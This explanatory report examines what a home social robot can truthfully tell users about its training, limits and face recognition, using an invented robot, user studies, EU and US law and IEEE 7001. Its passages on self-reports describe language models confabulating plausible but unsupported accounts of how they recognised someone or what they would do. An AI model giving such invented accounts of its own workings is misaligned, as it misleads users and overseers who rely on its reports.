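# What a Social Robot Can Tell Its Users About Its Training, Its Limits and How It Recognises Them

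## What users want to be told, and where a robot's answers come from

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Examples include Pepper, a humanoid with a tablet on its chest, Misty, which stands 36 centimetres tall on treads, and the small companion robots sold for the home. Many social robots now speak using a language model, which has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People who live with these robots have questions about how the maker trained them, what they cannot do and how they tell household members apart. Disclosure is the information people get about these matters, whether it is printed on the box, published on a website or spoken by the robot.

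Letting the robot answer is the awkward option, because a language model will produce a fluent sentence about its training or its camera whether or not it has access to the facts. Anyone who writes or judges a disclosure therefore has to ask where each answer came from.

Home companion robots are on sale but still far from polished. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), a report for the overseas edition of the People's Daily, describes a robot dog that China Mobile showed at a trade fair in Wuzhen. The robot wagged its head when the reporter stroked it and complimented the colour of the reporter's phone case, but its search for lost objects did not work in the crowded hall.

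### One greeting, and who controls each part of it

Wren is an invented home companion, knee-high and on wheels, with parts that real robots have. Several companies control them.

| Part of Wren | Who controls it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Body, camera, microphones | The maker | In the home |
| Face recognition | The maker, using a vision company's software | On the robot |
| Speech recognition and synthetic voice | A speech company | Online |
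| System prompt | The maker | On the maker's server |
| Language model | A model company, which rents it out | Online |
| Logs and transcripts | The maker, in rented cloud storage | Online |
| Remote operators | A contractor | In an office elsewhere |

At 7:42 Marta walks into her kitchen. Wren's camera takes a run of frames, and the face-recognition software finds a face in them and computes a face template, which is a list of numbers. It compares that list with the three templates the household stored when it set Wren up. Marta's comes closest, with a similarity score of 0.71. The maker has set the software to accept anything above 0.60, so the software passes on the name "Marta". (The time, the scores and the number of templates are all invented.)

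Marta says good morning. Wren sends the sound to the speech company and gets a line of text back. The maker's software then assembles a document that starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions the maker gives the language model before any conversation. Here the instructions are to be brief and cheerful and to give no medical advice. The rest of the document is a line stating that the speaker is Marta, the last few exchanges with her, and what she has just said. The software sends the document to the model company, whose language model returns a reply: "Good morning, Marta. Did the new pillow help?" The speech company turns the reply into sound and Wren plays it. Finally, the maker's software logs the time, the name and the score, and stores the transcript in the cloud for 30 days (this figure is also invented).

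No remote operator took part this time. An operator joins when Wren gets stuck or Marta asks for help, and can then see through the camera and steer the wheels.

Real robots work similarly. *ARIS* (Datta, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a Pepper robot that takes a majority vote over 15 camera frames to identify who is present, then adds the person's stored name and traits to the system prompt. The language model is Grok 2, and OpenAI's models transcribe speech and index old conversations. *Botson* (2026) describes a low-cost robot that sends its recordings to Google for transcription and the text to GPT-4o through a University of Michigan service. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses a Misty robot with Deepgram's speech recognition and Google's Gemini.

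Other designs divide the work between parts differently. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) replaces the chain of transcription, language model and synthetic voice with a single speech-to-speech model, which receives the user's voice directly, including its tone. The statement "the language model receives only text" is correct for Wren but would be false for that Pepper.

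Storage differs too. In 苏's report, Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre at a Shenzhen research institute, advises makers to process vision on the robot where they can and to send little to the cloud. Drawing on an investigation by The Verge, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that a researcher could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet. A consumer podcast episode, *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, warned that the fine print of a household robot may let a remote human operator look through its cameras.

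This division of labour limits what anyone can say about Wren. The maker did not pretrain the language model (the first, general training on very large data) or fine-tune it (the later, smaller training that shapes behaviour), so it depends on the model company for facts about both. The language model received the word "Marta" but no picture, template or score. If Marta asks how Wren recognised her, the model can write a charming reply about her smile, but nothing in the document it received would support that reply.

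### What people ask for

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) ran three workshops with twenty-two people at the University of Cambridge on robots that coach people in wellbeing. Six participants were visitors to a science festival, who first did a short exercise with a robot. The other sixteen saw only a video; twelve were attending a conference for women in computer science and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. Everyone filled in a worksheet on six ethical issues, including transparency.

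One of the four academics wrote that users need information about how the robot is trained "and how it is not trained". Another wanted the robot itself to share what it is, how it works, what it cannot offer and "what the limits are", and added that users may need to know "how the robot may or may not recognize them". A participant at the computer science conference warned that some of this may be "difficult to explain or clarify in terms most people understand".

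These remarks describe the problem well, but they are weak evidence that many users want this information. Only one person asked about training and one other about recognition, both in the group of four. Support for explaining limits was broader, with somebody in each of the three groups asking for the robot to state its abilities or limitations. The worksheet also mentioned transparency by name, so we can't tell from the workshops whether people would have raised it unprompted. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that designers at least give the robot a set of frequently asked questions that users can ask aloud.

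Prompting matters even more in *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in March and April 2024. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. They were asked about a fictional robot that combined the features of five products on Amazon. The researchers told participants that a company was developing it, and revealed the deception afterwards. One of the five products was Eilik, made by Energize Lab, the same company whose stored conversations were later left exposed.

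Late in the interview, interviewers asked participants directly what, if anything, they would want to know about the robot's conversational AI. About half, or nine or ten people, then wanted to know which model it used, what data it was trained on, and whether it would learn from them. Before that question, participants had talked mostly about cameras, microphones and where the data would end up, and nobody had mentioned risks specific to the AI, such as a model memorising personal details and repeating them to strangers.

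Most participants wanted privacy and security information through several channels, and most named the packaging or a website. Only a few preferred to hear it from the robot. People might answer differently about the robot's training, since these answers concerned only privacy and security. The interviews were also about an imaginary product, so they can't show what an owner would ask after a month. When asked for her concerns, one participant said, "I wouldn't even know where to begin".

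*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection. The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person watched four or five of 15 short videos of robots doing housework and read two of seven written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, participants wrote two questions about it and two more that such a robot ought to be able to answer, then rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped 144 entries, many of them commands phrased as questions ("Could you clean the fridge?"), and sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

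| Category | Share | A question from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of the task or of itself | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "Was the cat afraid of you?" |
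| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
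| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

People rated questions about potential issues as the most important, with an average of 4.01 out of 5, although these make up only 6.1 percent of the dataset. They ask what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. Why-questions, on which most research into explainable robots has concentrated, rank second from the bottom at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. The averages span a narrow range, and people differed a good deal in how important they found questions in general, so the ranking is better evidence about the top and bottom than about the order in the middle.

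Novices ask more about simple facts than experienced users do. Among the 76 participants who rated their experience with robots at 3 or lower on a seven-point scale, 23.3 percent of questions were about what the robot had done, compared with 15.7 percent among the other 24. Questions about the state of the surroundings made up 9.8 percent of the novices' questions and 3.1 percent of the experienced group's. The more experienced group asked more about potential issues and how the robot makes decisions.

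Hardly any questions in this dataset are about training, and only a small share are about technical details, but the study's design does not let us conclude that few people care about either. The instructions asked for questions about the robot's behaviour and its task, and the robots were doing chores rather than keeping anyone company. The researchers may also have cropped remote operators out of some clips, which would have removed the most obvious reason to ask who was really in control. As Wachowiak and colleagues point out, participants also saw each robot do each task only once. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year may well ask different questions, but none of these studies followed such a person.

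*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also bears on whether people want a robot's own assessment of its abilities. The study gave 112 people online and 14 in person different kinds of information about a robot arm's chances of completing kitchen chores, including a record of earlier attempts at a similar task and the robot's estimate of how it would do. Large majorities of the online group found both useful. In their written comments, 31 preferred the record and 30 the estimate. However, the "estimates" were real test results, so participants could safely trust them, whereas the estimates of a robot in a home may be wrong.

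### Where an answer can come from

"Transparency" covers several things, and the request "tell me how it works" can mean any of them. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable way to divide them.

Disclosure tells people how the system works in general, for example that Wren compares faces with stored templates and that another company supplies its language model. The law requires some disclosures whether or not anybody asks. An explanation accounts for one thing the robot did. If Wren greets Marta as Anna, the explanation might be that the frames were dark and Anna's template scored higher. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. A researcher might use it to find out which parts of the language model produced the remark about the pillow. Marta is unlikely to want the results in that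 form, but they could show whether an explanation she heard was true. Mazzola and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be convincing without reflecting the model's actual reasoning.

Whatever Marta wants to know, Wren's answer comes from one of four sources. Suppose she asks how it recognised her.

A fixed statement is an answer that people wrote in advance and the robot repeats. Wren might play a sentence from the maker: "I compare your face with the faces your household has stored." Its accuracy depends on the people who wrote it, and it can become outdated, for instance if an update adds voice recognition and nobody revises the text.

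The robot composes a looked-up answer from a stored document or log. Here the software fetches the entry for 7:42 and passes it to the language model, which turns it into "My face recognition matched you this morning with a score of 0.71, and it needs 0.60." The facts come from the log and the model only phrases them, although it can still misread them or add invented details.

*LogLook* (2026) shows how a system can keep such a record separate from the model's own account. A language model controls the robot arm and keeps notes, but it can lose facts when it rewrites them. The surrounding system therefore logs one line for every action, which gives the command and the gripper's measured position afterwards, or states that the command did not run. The model still judges whether the gripper picked up the intended cube, so a looked-up answer may correctly report what the robot did but be wrong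 about whether it worked.

A live reading comes from measuring the machine's current state. If Marta then asks whether the camera is still on, the software can check the camera and report the result. The Pepper framework with the speech-to-speech model already lets the language model call functions that return the state of the system. A live reading covers only what the software measures, so Marta cannot learn from "the camera is on" whether a remote operator is watching unless the software also checks that connection.

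A self-report is an answer the language model gives about itself without drawing on a document, log or sensor. "I'd know that smile anywhere" is a self-report, and so is "I recognised your face", although the second happens to be true. The model had no access to the face comparison. It wrote a likely sentence, and might well have written the same one on a robot that recognises people by voice. Wachowiak and colleagues call this confabulation and expect it wherever a robot's question-answering software lacks the relevant logs. A self-report that is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes would be introspection. Whether language models can introspect is a question for experiment.

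Marta hears all four answers in the same voice and with the same confidence, so she cannot tell their sources apart. The maker chooses the source for each question, and some of these choices are easy. The factual questions that novices favour need a log, so the maker has to decide in advance what the log will record. "Is it always watching?", the question Bell and colleagues used as their title, needs a live reading. A fixed statement or a stored document can explain how the language model learned to talk, using facts that the model company has to supply.

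The questions that people rate as most important are harder to answer. Logs and sensors cannot show what Wren would do if Marta fell in the bathroom tonight, because it has not happened. Somebody must have tested that situation, or a similar one, and written down the result. If nobody has, an honest fixed statement would say that the maker does not know. A language model left to answer by itself may instead promise to call for help.

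## What the law and technical standards require

If Wren were sold in the European Union, the law would require its maker to tell Marta that Wren is an AI and what happens to her personal data, but not how often Wren mistakes one person for another or what Wren would do if she fell. Most of these requirements come from the AI Act, which the EU has been phasing in since August 2024, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018.

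### Saying that the robot is an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider is a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, so the duty falls on Wren's maker even though another company supplies the language model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered.

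The message is simply that the user is dealing with something artificial, but the Commission is stricter about how it is delivered. A spoken line at the start of a conversation is enough, but an audible tone is not, and neither is a sentence in the manual or the terms and conditions. "This system uses LLMs" is also not enough on its own, because it names a technology without telling users what that means for them.

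Everyone who talks to Wren has to get the message, including a friend who visits months after Marta first heard it. Playing it at the start of every session is simpler than tracking who has heard it, which would require Wren to recognise people. The Commission also expects periodic reminders where users are children or elderly, or may become attached to the system, as with AI companions. Wren must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. A fixed statement triggered by the maker's software suits all of these cases, since the language model might depart from the set wording.

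The maker can leave the notice out if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Visible mechanical parts make the AI more obvious, while a human-sounding voice makes it less obvious. The exception covers AI in a home appliance that only helps to run the appliance, but not a robotic pet that looks very like the real animal.

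Wren falls somewhere between these examples. Nobody would mistake a knee-high machine on wheels for a person, but Wren has remote operators, so a visitor could reasonably wonder whether one of them is speaking. Children and old people may use it too, and the Commission does not let providers rely on the exception where the AI is less obvious to such users. The maker would be unwise to rely on it when the notice can be as short as "I am an AI".

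When an operator takes over, Article 50(1) does not require Wren to announce that a human is now looking through the camera.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. Breaching the Act's transparency obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

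Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but left this duty unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on synthetic text, sound and images. Wren's synthetic voice may need such marks. However, the Commission exempts sound that people hear once and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and listeners know that an AI produced the sound. The marks are for detection software, so Marta would not notice them.

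### Reading moods, guessing ages and recognising faces

Article 50(3) covers two other things a social robot might do. Emotion recognition infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice. Biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age or gender. An organisation that uses either must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, by the time of their first exposure. The Act requires the organisation to tell them only that the system is operating, not why.

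If an update let Wren guess from a voice whether the speaker is a child, so that it could choose simpler words, a care home using Wren would have to tell residents and visitors about this. Nobody would have to give that notice in Marta's kitchen, because the duty falls on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, and the Act does not count private users as deployers. The maker still has its own duties as provider, but they do not include giving this notice.

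The definition of emotion recognition also depends on the system's purpose. The speech-to-speech Pepper framework passes the user's tone of voice to its model. That would probably count as emotion recognition only if the maker intended the model to infer feelings. Guessing Marta's mood from a transcript would not count, because her words are not biometric data.

The software that recognises Marta identifies her as an individual and does not assign her to a group, so Article 50(3) does not apply. The European Commission also says Article 50(1) does not cover biometric recognition systems, because they do not hold an exchange with anyone. Article 50 therefore does not require anyone to tell users how a robot recognises them.

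### Instructions that stop at the organisation

Article 13 of the AI Act comes much closer to what people ask for. It requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover how well it works for particular groups of people and what data the provider used to train and test it. (Separate laws on publishing training data apply to some model companies.)

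However, the instructions go to deployers, to help them interpret the system's output and use it properly. The manager of a care home that bought Wren would receive them, but the Act does not require the manager to pass them on to residents. Marta, as a private user, would not receive them.

Wren may not be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not include conversation. The list does include emotion recognition and remote biometric identification. The latter means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A robot that recognises whoever walks into the kitchen comes close to that definition, even if its database holds only three faces. A maker should get legal advice before assuming that Article 13 does not apply to it.

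Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot model already on the market when the rules start will generally stay exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, even if it keeps selling new units.

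Consumer law gives buyers a little more information. The Commission notes that AI functions may be an essential characteristic of a service, in which case the trader must disclose them before the customer signs up, even if the AI is obvious. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires sellers of connected products to tell buyers what data the product can generate, whether it stores the data on the device or on a remote server, and how long it keeps them.

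### What the GDPR requires when a robot recognises someone

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless a listed exception applies. For a companion robot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Marta has to agree specifically to face recognition, and accepting Wren's general terms at setup would not be enough. Everyone else whose face the household enrols must also consent, with a parent deciding for a young child.

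The GDPR does not bind Marta when she uses Wren for purely household purposes, but it still binds companies that process personal data for such uses. Wren's maker decides what goes into the cloud log and how long it stays there, so it is responsible for that log. Its responsibility for the face templates is less clear because they never leave the robot. The maker could argue that it does not process them, but its software computes and compares them for a purpose it chose, so it is safer to assume that the GDPR's duties apply.

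Visitors are a harder problem because the software has to compute a template from a visitor's face before it can tell that the visitor is not Marta. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered a hotel that used cameras to recognise VIP guests who had consented to face recognition. It concluded that the hotel would also need consent from all the other guests whose faces the system scanned. A private kitchen is a different setting, but by the same reasoning Wren would need the plumber's consent before checking whether he is Marta.

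Articles 13 to 15 set out what people must be able to learn. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person concerned. The maker would have to tell Marta, when Wren collects her data:

- who the maker is, why it uses the data and on what legal basis
- who receives the data, or at least what kinds of company do, and whether the data leave the EU
- how long it keeps them
- that she can withdraw her consent, ask for a copy or for deletion, and complain to the authorities

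Article 14 covers personal data obtained from someone other than the person they concern. If Marta tells Wren about her neighbour's operation and the transcript goes to the cloud, the maker holds health data about a person who may never have seen the robot. The maker would normally have to inform the neighbour within a month, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it would surely rely on that exception.

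Article 15 lets Marta ask for the data the maker holds about her, including the log entry for 7:42, so in effect she has a legal right to a looked-up answer. The maker has a month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. Wren could give the answer aloud, because Article 12 allows companies to give information orally if the person asks for that and has proved their identity by other means. The maker would need a better check than a face match before Wren read out someone's records.

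These articles do not expressly require the maker to publish how often its face recognition goes wrong or to explain what a template is. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the GDPR's notice duties, but a separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would amend Articles 9 and 13, so anyone drafting a notice should check its status. In the United States, Illinois regulates face templates under its own biometric privacy law.

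*Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) explains why these duties are difficult to meet with robots. People tend to relate to a robot as if it were alive, so it may not occur to them that it is collecting and analysing data, or that other companies provide some of its functions. The article recommends that developers first map who collects each piece of data, where it goes, who processes and stores it, and when they erase it. Developers should then work out what different groups need to know, adapt the information to each, test it with users and show people where to find it. For Wren, the map would include the speech company, the model company, the cloud host and the operators' contractor.

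Companies' privacy policies have often left such things out. Around 2020, researchers looked for the policies of 15 consumer robot companies. Five had published none, and two had policies that covered only their websites. The researchers scored the other eight, including the makers of Roomba, Pepper and the small home robot Vector, on eight privacy principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, with up to 3 points for each principle. Dyson scored highest, with 14 out of 24, and Ecovacs lowest, with 6.

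Six of the eight companies scored zero on limiting what they collect, mainly because users had to accept everything or nothing. None gave specific details about the third parties it shared data with. Some were vague about how long they kept data, and the policy for MekaMon, a spider-legged gaming robot, did not cover the data the robot generated.

The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and they measure what the policies contain, which may differ from what the companies do. They are also several years old and don't measure compliance with the GDPR. A vague policy can be lawful, since Article 13 lets a company list only the categories of recipients. But someone who makes a request under Article 15 is normally entitled to the recipients' actual names, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service.

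### When the law demands an explanation

The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation, but only when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient.

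The Court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Companies cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

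Most of what Wren does falls outside this ruling. A greeting, a joke or even the wrong name has no legal or comparable effect on Marta. But if a home-care company let Wren score its clients' conversations and used the scores, with no human involved, to decide who got a nurse's visit, a client could demand an explanation.

The standard is still useful for ordinary answers. The explanation has to describe what the company actually applied, so a language model's plausible guess would fail, however clearly worded. The Court's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result also suits a robot in a kitchen. "I would not have used your name if the match had been below 0.60" is short, and the maker can check it against the software's settings.

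### Companion laws in California and New York

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Voice assistants in stand-alone speakers are exempt only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Wren remembers Marta's new pillow and asks about it, so Wren's maker could hardly rely on that exemption.

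The operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also publish its protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

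New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025 and has no exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human at the beginning of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The law covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Wren remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It is debatable whether "Did the new pillow help?" is a question about emotions, but a companion robot is likely to ask one eventually.

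Both states are more precise about timing than the EU, which leaves the frequency of reminders to the provider. Neither state's law requires the robot to explain how it recognises anyone or how its makers trained it.

### A scale for explanations

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, offers end users more than any of these laws. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including end users, bystanders and accident investigators. The table below paraphrases the levels for end users. It assumes that Wren comes with a manual that includes example situations but with no practice material, both of which are invented details.

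| Level | What the end user gets | Does Wren provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | – |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example situations | Yes |
| 2 | Interactive material for practising with the system | No |
| 3 | A brief, immediate answer to "Why did you do that?" | Only if the software looks up the cause |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | Not reliably |
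| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | No |

The standard treats transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. A language model that answers both kinds of question at any hour therefore does not meet level 4 if it invents the answers. For "Why did you call me Anna?", Wren could reach level 3 by fetching the two similarity scores from a log, if the maker records the runner-up as well as the winner. "Why did you ask about my pillow?" is harder, because the log would contain the language model's input but not the reason it produced that remark.

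Answering level 4 questions, such as what Wren would do if Marta fell, requires test results or rules that the software is certain to follow. As described so far, Wren is at level 1.

The table below sets out what each rule would give people who use or meet Wren, and what it would leave out.

| Duty | Recipient | Content | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone who talks to Wren | That it is an AI | Training, limits, recognition and human operators |
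| AI Act, Article 50(3) | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation by an organisation | That the system is operating | Private homes; recognising a particular person |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Organisations using high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, risks and, where appropriate, training data | Household users and care-home residents |
| GDPR, Articles 9, 13 and 14 | People whose data the maker uses | A request for explicit consent to face recognition; purposes, recipients, storage and rights | Error rates; a workable way to ask visitors |
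| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone who asks for their own data | A copy of the data and, normally, the names of recipients | Anything the maker did not record |
| GDPR, Article 15, as applied in C-203/22 | People subject to significant automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied | Nearly all robot conversation |
| California and New York companion laws | Users in those states | That the companion is not human, with reminders | Training, recognition and most limits |
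| IEEE 7001-2021 (voluntary) | End users | From a manual up to answers about past and hypothetical behaviour | No legal force |

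## Stating how the robot was trained

Different companies trained different parts of Wren at different times, and some parts weren't trained. An accurate account therefore has to describe each part separately and support every sentence with a document. The maker can't skip this work by asking the language model, because its answer would be a self-report.

| Layer | Who holds the facts | What is usually public | What the maker may never learn |
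|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the language model | The model company | The kinds of data, in broad terms | How much came from each source or language |
| Fine-tuning of the language model | The model company, and the maker if it trains the model further | A few sentences | Which answers the training rewarded |
| Speech and face recognition | The speech company and the vision company | Often nothing | Whose voices and faces they used |
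| Movement | The maker | Whatever it chooses to publish | Nothing, unless it buys a model in |
| System prompt (no training) | The maker | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Household data | The maker and every supplier that receives a copy | Privacy policies | What suppliers actually do with their copies |

### Where training starts and stops

In pretraining, the model company had the language model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and adjusted the model's internal numbers slightly as it went. Fine-tuning continued these adjustments on smaller sets of text, typically example conversations and answers that people or other models had rated. Nobody can tell by listening to Wren whether its habit of asking how people slept came from pretraining, fine-tuning or the system prompt.

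Wren's system prompt includes an instruction not to give medical advice. The maker could delete that instruction without retraining the language model, so the statement "We trained Wren not to give medical advice" would be false.

Face recognition causes similar confusion. The vision company trained its model on other people's faces before Marta bought the robot. When her household set Wren up, the software stored three templates and did not change the model. A training statement should describe this as storing a template, although people will naturally say that Wren "learned" Marta's face.

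How much the maker knows about the robot's movement depends on how it built the robot. Suppose, as an invented example, that the maker wrote Wren's driving rules by hand, trained only a small obstacle detector, using 12,000 pictures from 40 homes, and kept the pictures. It could then answer questions about that training by checking them.

Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether a robot would learn from them. Wren cannot answer this well with just yes or no, because the stored conversation that lets it ask about the pillow changes what the language model reads but not the model itself. Training on household data would mean a company using Marta's transcripts to adjust a model that would then serve other people too, and deleting the transcripts after 30 days would not undo that.

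The maker has to read its contracts with the speech company and the model company before it can say that nobody may train on Marta's conversations.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Two kinds of document would cover most of what a maker needs to know about a part. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, records why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses it suits. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, records a trained model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its results for different groups of people. Wren's maker could write both for its obstacle detector.

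For large language models, companies more often publish system cards, which are long and mostly about safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* has sections on sabotage, cyberattacks, biological risks and the model's possible welfare. Training data tends to get much less space. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes an earlier Anthropic card's passage on data, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated. The passage gives no amounts.

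A robot maker should also be careful with test results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". An elderly owner's kitchen is very likely a setting nobody tested.

### The EU's public summaries

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU, including free and open-source models, to publish a summary of the training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market when the requirement began. The requirement will not normally cover software that only transcribes speech or compares faces, because it is not general-purpose, so Wren's maker has to ask its suppliers what that software was trained on.

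The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the company must:

- choose one of three size bands for each type of data (for text, the highest is more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words)
- name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type
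- list the websites it took most from, meaning the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- state whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models

It does not have to give the exact mix of sources, and it describes demographic features of the data only where that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. The section on user data excludes data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. If Wren's maker had fine-tuned the language model, the maker's own files might be the only record of the data used.

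The European Commission expects the summaries to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are. The form's three very broad size bands don't help much with that, because a company like Wren's maker needs proportions. The form suits copyright holders better, since they want to know whether a company used their work.

Many companies have also filled it in poorly or not at all. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab could find none. Four of the 46 are Gemini Robotics models, which Google makes for robots. A maker that used one of them to control a robot's body might find less information about that model's training than about the language model's.

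In August 2026, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

### What a model company owes the robot's maker

Model companies must also give documentation directly to businesses that build on their models. The law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires this documentation to give those businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail, and its *Model Documentation Form* shows who should receive each item.

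Wren's maker would get the types of data, the broad categories of source (such as web crawling or user data) and a general description of how the model company cleaned them. The form reserves the following for the authorities, which see them only on request:

- how the company selected its data
- how much data it used
- which subjects, regions and languages the data cover
- what it did about biases in the data
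- how the training process worked

The subjects and languages are what Wren's maker would most like to know. The form even gives healthcare as an example of a subject.

The maker can ask for more information. Under the code's transparency chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, signatories promise to give a business further information, normally within 14 days, if it needs this to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers to a form for requesting documentation. The promise seems to cover questions such as "Have you tested this model in conversations with people who have dementia?"

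Model companies can withhold trade secrets, and whoever receives information from the documentation form must respect its confidentiality. Wren's maker could learn something it isn't allowed to tell Marta, so its letter asking for the information should also ask for permission to publish the answer. Most free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties, unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk.

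### What one summary gives a robot maker

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. Suppose that Wren's language model were GPT-6 Astra (also invented).

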